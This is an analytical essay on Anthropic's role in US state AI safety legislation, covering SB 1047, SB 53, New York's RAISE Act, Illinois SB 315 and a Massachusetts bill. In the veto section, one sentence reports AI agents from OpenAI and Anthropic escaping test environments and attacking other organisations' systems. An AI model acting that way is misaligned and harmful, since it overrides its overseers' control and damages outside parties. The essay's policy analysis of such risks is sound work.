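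Anthropic also expected detailed rules to go out of date quickly, since evaluation methods can become obsolete within months. Amodei draws on the company's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety plan in which Anthropic repeatedly drew lines that seemed important beforehand and silly afterwards. He fears that a law with the same fault would produce "safety theater", wasting companies' time and discrediting safety legislation in general.

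Anthropic's own framework shows how quickly such texts can become outdated. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes deliberate cyberattacks, because a model that helps a hacker is doing what its user intends. Eleven months later, Amodei (2026) called for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and his main example of the danger was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. A statute copied from the 2025 text would not have required any company to plan for such attacks.

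A law can require more than disclosure and still change with the technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to let an agency update the rules and set minimum standards based on the industry's best practices. Anthropic (2025) accepted part of this when it endorsed the California bill and said regulators should be able to update rules as AI advances. Bommasani and colleagues use building codes as an example of strict rules that keep changing. California's codes specify the height of a stair, and people still build houses there. The comparison is limited because building codes developed through long trial and error with a technology that changes slowly.

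Perhaps the most ambitious part of Anthropic's case is that disclosure will produce the evidence for better laws later. Amodei hopes that as companies publish what they find, legislators will learn which dangers are real and can target those without burdening everyone else. Amodei wants strong rules if the evidence turns out to be strong. Companies had room to be more open. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks.

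However, a careless developer produces very little evidence. Acme's afternoon of questions would probably turn up almost nothing, while a company that tested thoroughly and published every alarming result might look more dangerous than Acme. Stanford Law School adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples show only that disclosure alone does not solve a large problem. A more favourable case is trans fat, which American food companies have had to list on labels since 2006. Many changed their recipes, and in 2015 the government moved to ban the main source of trans fat.

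Anthropic had roughly this sequence in mind, but going from the label to the decision on a ban took nine years, even though laboratories could measure trans fat reliably. In March 2025 Anthropic had said that powerful AI might arrive as early as the end of 2026. If so, there was very little time for companies to publish their results, for researchers to learn from them and for Congress to pass a second law.

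Finally, Anthropic argues that a narrow law would spare small firms. Most of the advocacy groups agree with that aim, though a revenue threshold could miss a dangerous model if training became much cheaper. Their bigger objection is that most of the companies still covered already publish safety plans, so the law would require what they already do voluntarily. Anthropic itself says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have similar plans. OpenAI had already promised, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, subject to redactions.

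Anthropic considers this an advantage because not every company published a plan, and competition might lead those that did to cut back as their models became more powerful. A law would require them to keep publishing but would not stop them from promising less, so it would do more to preserve the practice of publishing than to protect the public. The technology industry makes a similar complaint. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes an analyst for the trade group Chamber of Progress, who objected that the California bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Many safety advocates would accept that description and conclude that the law should also deal with the harm.

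A weak law might also delay a stronger one, since companies can ask legislators to wait and see how it works. This danger seems greater in Congress than in the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the California law a good first step but warns against copying it nationally, because California can revise its laws fairly easily, while Congress may take years to amend one even when most people agree it should. If a federal law also overrode state laws, states could not make up for its weaknesses. Amodei's June 2025 essay had suggested that a national transparency standard could supersede the state ones.

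By June 2026 California and New York both had transparency laws, but Anthropic was asking for more. Amodei wrote that such measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". This change of position is weak evidence that mandatory disclosure works as Anthropic hoped, because Amodei attributed it to the newest models' capabilities and not to anything disclosed under the new laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published that February, judged it too early to assess in detail how the laws would affect companies' practices or the risks.

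## SB 1047 and the dispute over enforcement before harm occurs

Anthropic's 2025 proposal followed a long argument over a stronger bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to avoid a catastrophe. The bill's supporters wanted the state to be able to sue a careless developer before anyone was harmed, while Anthropic wanted the state, in most cases, to wait until harm had occurred.

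### The bill as introduced

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, in the California Legislature on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security Project Action.

The first version of SB 1047 covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about five times as many as GPT-4. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. It set no minimum training cost, so as training became cheaper, it would have applied to smaller companies.

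SB 1047 mainly targeted "hazardous capability", meaning a model's ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause. These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause added other threats of similar severity.

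Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. It could rule one out if, for example, the new model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than an existing model that was plainly harmless. A developer that ruled out such a capability certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties.

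A developer that could not rule out the danger needed security good enough to stop sophisticated attackers from stealing the model's weights, and had to be able to shut down the model and its copies promptly. It also had to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", similar to the safety plans that Anthropic and others had adopted voluntarily. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not gain a hazardous capability, or that safeguards would prevent a disaster if it did. It had to name specific tests and the results that would count as safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to conduct audits, using outside auditors "as appropriate", and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained.

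A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the protocols, annual certificates of compliance, and reports of safety incidents. It could also add criteria that the protocols had to meet. It would not issue permits, so the bill was not a licensing scheme.

SB 1047 relied on the attorney general, who could sue a developer for breaking the bill's rules. The state did not have to show that the model had hurt anyone. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, not counting staff, for a first violation and 30% for a later one. A company that had spent $200 million on those costs risked a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation.

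### What enforcement before harm means

Pre-harm enforcement is a government's power to sue or stop a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has happened. Police can similarly arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, and a health inspector can close a filthy kitchen before a customer falls ill. Pre-harm enforcement restricts developers less than licensing does, because they can go ahead without permission and the state has to persuade a judge to intervene. It is still more restrictive than ordinary liability, under which the state or the victims usually have to wait for an injury.

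Acme, the imaginary developer, had a safety plan that consisted of an afternoon of questions about weapons. If its chemistry model had been large enough for SB 1047 to cover it, the attorney general could have sued as soon as Acme adopted the plan, before the group used the model to make a nerve agent. The attorney general could have argued that one afternoon of testing gave no reasonable assurance of safety.

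Acme is an easy case, though. The law on drunk driving works well partly because researchers know how alcohol affects drivers and police can measure a driver's alcohol level with a breathalyser. In 2024 nobody had an equivalent for AI models. If a developer had tested its model for ten weeks and the attorney general's experts thought it should have used different tests, a judge would have had little established science to rely on. Anthropic based most of its argument on this difficulty.

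### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

By the summer, Wiener had narrowed the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Senate had passed it by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter was headed "support if amended", a standard position in California politics.

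Anthropic agreed with much of the bill's purpose. It thought that models would probably be able to cause catastrophes in the near future and that private companies had too little incentive to prevent them. It wanted the law to require large developers to publish safety plans and be honest about them, and to give developers a reason to make the plans work. It called these aims the bill's "safety core" and proposed removing most of the rest.

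Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before harm occurs, citing its experience with its own voluntary safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The policy was less than a year old and the first of its kind. Anthropic concluded that the field needed experiments, and that state officials enforcing detailed standards might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

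This is good evidence that safety plans need frequent revision, but weaker evidence that no court could recognise a hopeless plan. Surgical techniques also change, yet judges and juries decide whether surgeons took reasonable care by hearing experts and comparing the surgeon with competent colleagues. Anthropic itself said that several leading developers already had safety plans, so a court could have compared Acme's plan with theirs.

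Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division. It considered the agency's mandate broad and vague, and pointed out that the staff would have no experience building frontier models. An agency with so much latitude might harm start-ups and independent developers, depending on its politics. Anthropic would have let an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, raise the thresholds so that the law covered fewer models over time.

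Anthropic thought other provisions had little to do with catastrophes. One would have required uniform prices for computing power and access to models. Another would have made cloud companies check whether large customers planned to train a covered model. Anthropic said this duplicated federal requirements, but the duplication was incomplete because the US Commerce Department had not finalised its main rule on such checks, which it proposed in January 2024.

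### Deterrence as the alternative

Anthropic proposed replacing pre-harm enforcement with what it called deterrence. Each large developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. The state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to publish or carry out its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor plan had contributed to the catastrophe would share the liability, even if a terrorist or some other user had been the immediate cause.

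Anthropic explained this last point by comparing AI with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers have a duty to investigate how people might misuse their models and to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

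Under this proposal, as under the 2025 framework, the state could not have done anything about Acme's plan before the nerve agent attack. Even after the attack, the special liability rule might not have applied, because it covered only mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the bill did not define how many deaths counted as mass casualties.

Like all liability rules, deterrence is also limited by what a company can pay. And it works only on developers who think a disaster is possible. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, because "honest skeptics" could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, at their own peril. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who analysed the letter, found the remark astonishing. If the sceptics were wrong, most of the harm would fall on other people.

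The exception for imminent risks would have been of limited use. Anthropic did not want developers to file their plans with the state, and it wanted to abolish the only office with a duty to study them, so the attorney general would have had trouble learning that a risk was imminent, except from a whistleblower or from what the developer chose to publish.

Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made every change the company requested. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the bill.

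### What the legislature accepted

The Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| What Anthropic asked for | Its reason | What the final bill did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harm, act only on a missing or ignored safety plan, false statements or an imminent catastrophic risk | Officials might enforce the wrong precautions | Allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek a court order over any violation | In part |
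| Count the quality of the plan when judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Developers would have a reason to write plans that work | Added such a clause | In full |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Vague mandate and no experience of frontier models | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency and a new Board of Frontier Models | In part |
| Let an existing agency raise the thresholds | The law could narrow as knowledge improved | Let the agency reset the computing threshold, but with the new board's approval | In part |
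| Delete the rule on uniform prices | Unrelated to catastrophes | The legislature's summary mentions no such rule, and Anthropic did not complain of it again | Apparently in full |
| Delete the checks on cloud customers | Duplicated federal rules | Kept them | No |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report lies about a safety plan or failure to follow it | Broad wording might encourage leaks of company secrets | Also protected reports of an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
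| Drop whistleblower rules for contractors and subcontractors | Could reach thousands of businesses, even food vendors | Kept them | No |
| Demand less precise and repeatable tests | Methods change, and one training run can last months | Asked for a reasonable testing procedure, but also for repeatable records where possible | In part |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has finished testing it | The wording created a possible catch-22 | Exempted reasonable evaluation from the duties before release | In full |
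| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Not essential to the bill's aims | Replaced the sworn certificate with a statement of compliance | In full |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete the catch-all clause | Defence is a federal matter, and the clause was vague | Did neither | No |
| Have developers publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it | No agency would need the filing | Required publication, but also a copy for the attorney general and longer storage | In part |
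| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater | Small companies would escape the rules | Set a $10 million minimum and a computing threshold | In part |
| Secure a dangerous model's weights instead of deleting them | Deletion destroys a valuable asset | No longer named deletion as a remedy, but did not adopt the alternative | In part |
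| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | A short deadline distracts people from the incident | Kept 72 hours | No |

Anthropic got four of its 16 requests in full or nearly in full, and seven in part. This count is a poor measure of how far the bill moved toward Anthropic's position, because it gives a change in a reporting deadline the same weight as the abolition of an agency. On the issue that mattered most to the company, the legislature conceded a lot but kept a major exception.

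The final penalties were narrower than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic had been willing to let the state punish a developer for lying about its safety plan, even if nobody was hurt. Under the final text, a lie that caused no harm and no imminent threat could lead to a court order but not a civil penalty. However, the legislature expanded the power to seek court orders in August by removing an earlier limit on when the attorney general could ask for one.

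The legislature also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the negligence standard, which is easier to meet. But the final bill was stricter than the first version in requiring a yearly independent audit from 2026. It also still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could therefore have asked a court to keep Acme's model off the market until Acme tested it properly. If the judge had agreed, Acme would have had to obey, though it would have paid no penalty for its original plan.

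### The August letter

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) sent the governor, Gavin Newsom, a letter signed by Amodei. He described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this.

Amodei now thought companies like Anthropic could manage the cost of compliance. He valued the requirement that developers publish safety plans, because some still had none and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He also liked that the bill tied a developer's liability to the quality of its plan, which he expected to encourage research into what reduces risk.

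Amodei's remaining worries were mostly about the enforcement powers still in the bill. The Government Operations Agency could issue only non-binding guidance on safety plans, but it could issue binding rules for auditors, who would have to check whether a developer was meeting all its duties, including reasonable care. The state might impose its preferred precautions through the auditors, although Amodei thought this unlikely. He called the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm "a vector for overreach". He hoped officials would use these powers sparingly if Newsom signed the bill.

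Anthropic also saw the problem as urgent. In the letter, Amodei expected that serious misuse might become possible in one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. But he never explicitly asked Newsom to sign the bill, and offered the list of pros and cons to inform the governor's decision.

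Amodei named incentives to make safety plans effective as one of three essential elements of any law. He warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Anthropic's later framework, proposed in 2025, nevertheless relied on transparency and left those incentives out.

### The other companies and the veto

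OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the amendments. OpenAI told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and that rules on catastrophic risks should come from the federal government. Meta objected that developers would hesitate to publish their models' weights if they might be held responsible for what other people did with them. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said the decision was tough but California should probably pass the bill. He had warned about the dangers of AI for years, so his support was less surprising than another company owner's would have been.

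Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. The public seems to have supported it. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording a supporter and an opponent of the bill had agreed was fair.

The legislature passed the final version at the end of August. The vote was 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In May, only one senator had voted against a stronger version.

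Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. Newsom said he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

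Many of the bill's supporters regarded Newsom's stated reasons as a pretext. Opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small developers alone, and Wiener had added the $100 million minimum to reassure them. The first version would have covered some cheaper models if they performed as well as the largest ones, but not the small, specialised models that Newsom mentioned. His stated reasons also had little to do with Anthropic's complaint, since none of Anthropic's amendments would have extended the bill to small models and one would have let the state narrow it further.

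Two years later Newsom returned to some of the bill's ideas, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. In September 2026 he ordered two state agencies to recommend how California could require a "kill switch", outside safety evaluators and independent checks of developers' safety plans (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He asked for the recommendations by 16 November and suggested that he might call a special session of the legislature to act on them. The order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Every version of SB 1047 had required developers to be able to shut a model down, and Anthropic had not asked the legislature to remove that requirement.

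### Whether the amendments were worth making

Some safety advocates thought Wiener had made a bad deal. He dropped from the bill the power to fine developers before harm occurred, the new agency and the stricter standard of care. In return, Anthropic wrote a letter calling the bill probably worthwhile. This outcome was possible because Anthropic had promised its support only if all its requested changes were made. No other large developer changed sides.

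Defenders of the amendments can give two replies. The first is that the amendments improved the bill by making the state less likely to enforce a bad standard. Several people without a frontier lab to protect agreed. Samuel Hammond, a think tank economist who had opposed the bill, called the amended version very reasonable, and Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, said the changes further addressed his two main concerns. The second reply is that the bill lost less than it seemed to. Cohen thought this because companies' lawyers would probably advise them to follow the rules anyway.

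The defenders can also argue that the amendments made the bill easier to pass. Amodei's letter helped Wiener answer the charge that no developer could accept the law. But opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine as the bill became milder, and the governor vetoed it. The industry's campaign also grew over those months, so the vote might have been closer without the amendments. Still, the outcome does not suggest that the concessions won over the people whose opposition mattered.

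### Amodei's account in 2026

In December 2026 Amodei described these events again in a long post on X, replying to a critic of Anthropic's record on legislation. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a complete translation in its article *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

Amodei recalls that Anthropic soon concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive, and that all the large companies hated the bill far more than they hated most legislation. Amodei is fairly sure the original bill never had any chance of becoming law.

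Amodei therefore looked for a compromise. He writes that he spent many hours a day for several weeks reading the bill, asking other companies about their objections and studying how regulation had worked in other industries. He drafted several alternative designs for the law and discussed them with Wiener's team. Anthropic's lawyers turned one into formal amendments, and Amodei wrote most of the July letter. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Amodei believes it nearly succeeded, but the companies decided the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to weaken it further for them. After the August letter, he also called Newsom to repeat the company's position.

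Much of this fits the documents from 2024. In a July letter, Anthropic blamed the broad opposition on provisions outside the bill's core and proposed changes to widen support. In August, Amodei complained that the bill's proponents had underestimated this problem until very late. Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's lead on state and local policy, signed the July letter, but chief executives often write letters that others sign.

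In 2026 Amodei presents the amendments mainly as an attempt to save a bill that could not pass, whereas in July 2024 Anthropic mainly argued that the original bill was a mistake because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. In 2025 he gave a similar reason to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, whose article *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes him as saying that the required tests would have been "too rigid" and that the company had "mixed feelings". Both motives can be genuine, but if Anthropic thought the original bill unwise, it would probably have asked for many of the same changes even if Newsom had been eager to sign.

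Amodei is probably right that the original bill could not have become law, since Newsom vetoed the amended version and would hardly have signed a stricter one. Amodei's own account helps explain why the amended bill failed too. He says Anthropic was not yet a large company in 2024, so by his reasoning its support could not meet the condition he had identified, and the bill had little chance once the larger companies refused to change their positions.

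In ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener calls SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments the large AI companies had already made. That is true of the safety plans, which 16 companies promised to publish when they met at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But none of those companies had promised to let a state attorney general sue them over the plans' quality, and this was the part of the bill they fought.

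Wiener's comments on the negotiations are closer to Amodei's. He said in August 2024 that he had accepted a number of reasonable amendments from Anthropic, though not all that it proposed, and believed he had met its core concerns. A year later, when Anthropic backed his next AI bill, he told KQED that it could be hard to tell where AI companies would stand on safety, but added, "Never Anthropic." He was thanking the company for its help at the time, so the compliment is weak evidence of what he thought of the 2024 negotiations.

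Others who worked for the bill explained its defeat differently. Soon after the veto, some of them said that Anthropic had wavered but came to favor the bill once the legislature took up its suggestions. They mostly blamed wealthy technology investors with long-standing ties to Newsom, such as Ron Conway. If these investors were decisive, Newsom might have vetoed the bill even if OpenAI or Google had stayed neutral.

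Amodei goes further and argues that the safety advocates did lasting damage. He says they promoted too strong a bill and turned it into a partisan fight on social media, which unintentionally helped create the coalition against AI regulation that was so powerful in 2025 and 2026. The fight over SB 1047 did bring many of the bill's opponents together. But some of the same investors kept campaigning after the August amendments, and the trade group Chamber of Progress objected to California's much milder transparency bill the following year. People who oppose a disclosure law would probably have organised against any AI safety bill with a real chance of passing.

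## State laws after the veto, from SB 53 to Massachusetts

In the two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois enacted milder AI safety laws, and the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would go further than all three. Anthropic eventually supported them all, though it criticised New York's at first.

All four measures cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. In California and Massachusetts, a catastrophe means roughly 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. None of the four requires developers to take reasonable care, as SB 1047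 would have, or lets the state block a dangerous model.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 | Massachusetts: Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Reports required, as in California and New York | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
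| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside checks | None | Probably none, though accounts differ | Yearly audit of compliance | Yearly audit of compliance, and an independent evaluation of the models' dangers at least every 120 days |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Passed by the Senate, under negotiation with the House |
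| Anthropic | Endorsed it | Criticised the 2025 bill, supported the final law | Supported it | Supports it |
| Other labs | OpenAI wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance | OpenAI wanted it to match California's law | OpenAI supported it | OpenAI and Google oppose it |
| Safety groups | Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored it | Secure AI Project backed it | Secure AI Project backed it | In favour |

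### California's SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Its leaders were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court. The group's final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025. It recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification of companies' claims, but took no position on any particular bill.

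The report helped Scott Wiener return to AI safety regulation after the veto. His new bill, SB 53, had begun the year with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, which he could now present as the advice of the governor's own experts. Cuéllar has since agreed to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, though the report had put more weight on outside verification than Anthropic's own proposal did that summer.

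In SB 53, Wiener left out the parts of SB 1047 that the industry had fought hardest: the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers. The attorney general can seek fines only for breaches such as failing to file a report, making a false statement or failing to follow a safety plan. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, rather than SB 1047's 72 hours, a change Anthropic had requested in 2024. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it.

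Legislators weakened the bill again shortly before the final vote. The July version required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the September version did not. They also narrowed the whistleblower protections, which had covered contractors and unpaid advisers, to employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger might not qualify. In 2024, Anthropic had asked Wiener to leave out contractors, but this does not show who asked for the change in 2025. The protections are broader in one respect than Anthropic wanted in 2024, because they cover employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law.

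Anthropic became the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a few days after the audit requirement was removed from the bill. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company would still prefer a federal standard but called the bill "a solid blueprint for AI governance", according to AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*. The rest of the industry was less supportive. In August, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom that developers who signed the European Union's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, should count as complying with state rules. Two executives of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that state AI laws might unconstitutionally restrict commerce between states. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

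### Whether Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53

In his December 2026 post on X, Amodei claims that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53. Anthropic's endorsement of the bill gives this claim some support, since it named three improvements. The company worried that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

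But Anthropic offered these when the text was almost final, as ways to build on the law later, and did not make its support depend on them. It did not ask for the audits to be restored, and it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

Most of Anthropic's other public statements from that summer are evidence against Amodei's claim. In June, Clark said that state bills should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive". SB 53 was already stronger than the framework Anthropic had published in July, which did not require incident reports.

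Anthropic may have pushed for more in private. California's lobbying disclosures would not show this, because companies have to name the bills they lobbied on but not what they asked for. The public evidence supports Amodei's claim only to the extent that Anthropic named some improvements it would have liked, and there is little sign that it pushed for them while Wiener was still negotiating the text.

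In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major technology company to publish its plan for following the law, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025). Anthropic said the law meant that companies' commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later", though a developer can still weaken its safety plan openly.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. The bill was closer to SB 1047 because it required reasonable safeguards and banned unreasonably risky releases. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

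Anthropic took no formal position, but Clark criticised the bill on X. He thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear for companies to know how to comply, and that the state might penalise developers for faulty safety plans before they could fix them. He expected the 72-hour deadline and a vague definition of "safety incident" to produce so many trivial reports that they would distract people from serious ones. He also warned that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies.

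Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, replied that much of this was misleading. RAISE applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so it did not threaten small ones, and courts normally reserve the largest fines for the worst violations. Banks and insurers in New York already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and an AI developer's first report could be short. Bores thought that a right to correct violations would make the law ineffective. He was also surprised that Clark said so little about the dangers the bill addressed, given how often Anthropic had stressed them.

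Bores had the stronger argument about small companies. A developer that spends $100 million on training is not small by any ordinary standard, and opponents of AI safety bills had been making the same charge since SB 1047. Clark was more convincing about definitions, since a developer that must report within 72 hours needs to know what to report. Both had a point about the right to correct violations, which would protect a developer that made an honest mistake but would also let a careless one ignore a duty until the state complained, and then comply without paying anything.

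Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to rewrite much of it. OpenAI had pressed her to match California's law and go no further, according to Terms.Law (2026), and the rewritten law mostly matches it. The rewrite removed the requirement for reasonable safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. But it kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

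Accounts conflict on whether New York requires independent audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the state dropped an audit requirement during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. The Springfield Business Journal reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The first account is more likely to be right, because *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require any audits.

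Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final law, which was much weaker than the version Bores had defended. The changes addressed Clark's complaint about fines and some of his complaints about definitions, but not his complaint about the deadline.

### Audits in Illinois

In 2026, Anthropic began asking for more than disclosure. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED (2026) that the transparency laws had been an important start but "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. Fernandez attributed this to AI's rapid advance.

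Illinois was the first state to act on this idea. Its SB 315 uses much the same definitions and thresholds as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The House passed it unanimously in late May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The first audits are due in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

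The safety groups and Anthropic both helped shape the bill's details. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the bill to answer concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors must protect company secrets. They also postponed the audits by a year and stated that the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

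This time OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting the bill, and the opposition came from trade groups, including one that Andreessen Horowitz backs. According to Capitol News Illinois, TechNet, another industry group, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the auditors only have to check whether a company has followed the law and its own plan. For example, whether a developer ran the ten weeks of tests it promised is mostly a question of fact.

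The audit's narrow scope makes it workable but also limits its value. An auditor could catch a company that lied about its tests, which neither California nor New York can easily do without a whistleblower, but Illinois does not require the auditor to judge whether the tests were any good.

### Independent evaluations in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts AI provisions are part of a long economic development bill that also covers food trucks, liquor licences and electric bicycles. They would require each large developer to hire an outside evaluator to assess how likely its models are to cause each type of catastrophe, whatever the developer's own plan requires. The evaluator would also consider how far the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes them harder to control.

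Reports differ on whether the evaluations would take place every four months or every six because legislators changed the text. The committee draft, the Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5527*, required one at least every 180 days. The Senate's base text, *Senate No. 3178*, did not require any. On 23 July 2026 Senator Michael Rush offered an amendment, *Senate No. 3224*, that restored the evaluations and set the maximum interval at 120 days. The Senate passed the bill with the 120-day rule the next day, so four months is correct for the current version. That version uses 180 days only as the deadline for developers to update their own risk reports.

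Under Rush's amendment, the evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted safety documents. It would review the developer's latest risk report, judge whether the developer had redacted too much, and state any disagreement with its conclusions. It would publish its findings, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. If Acme, the imaginary developer, tested its model for only an afternoon, its customers and the attorney general could read the evaluator's criticism, but Acme could keep selling the model.

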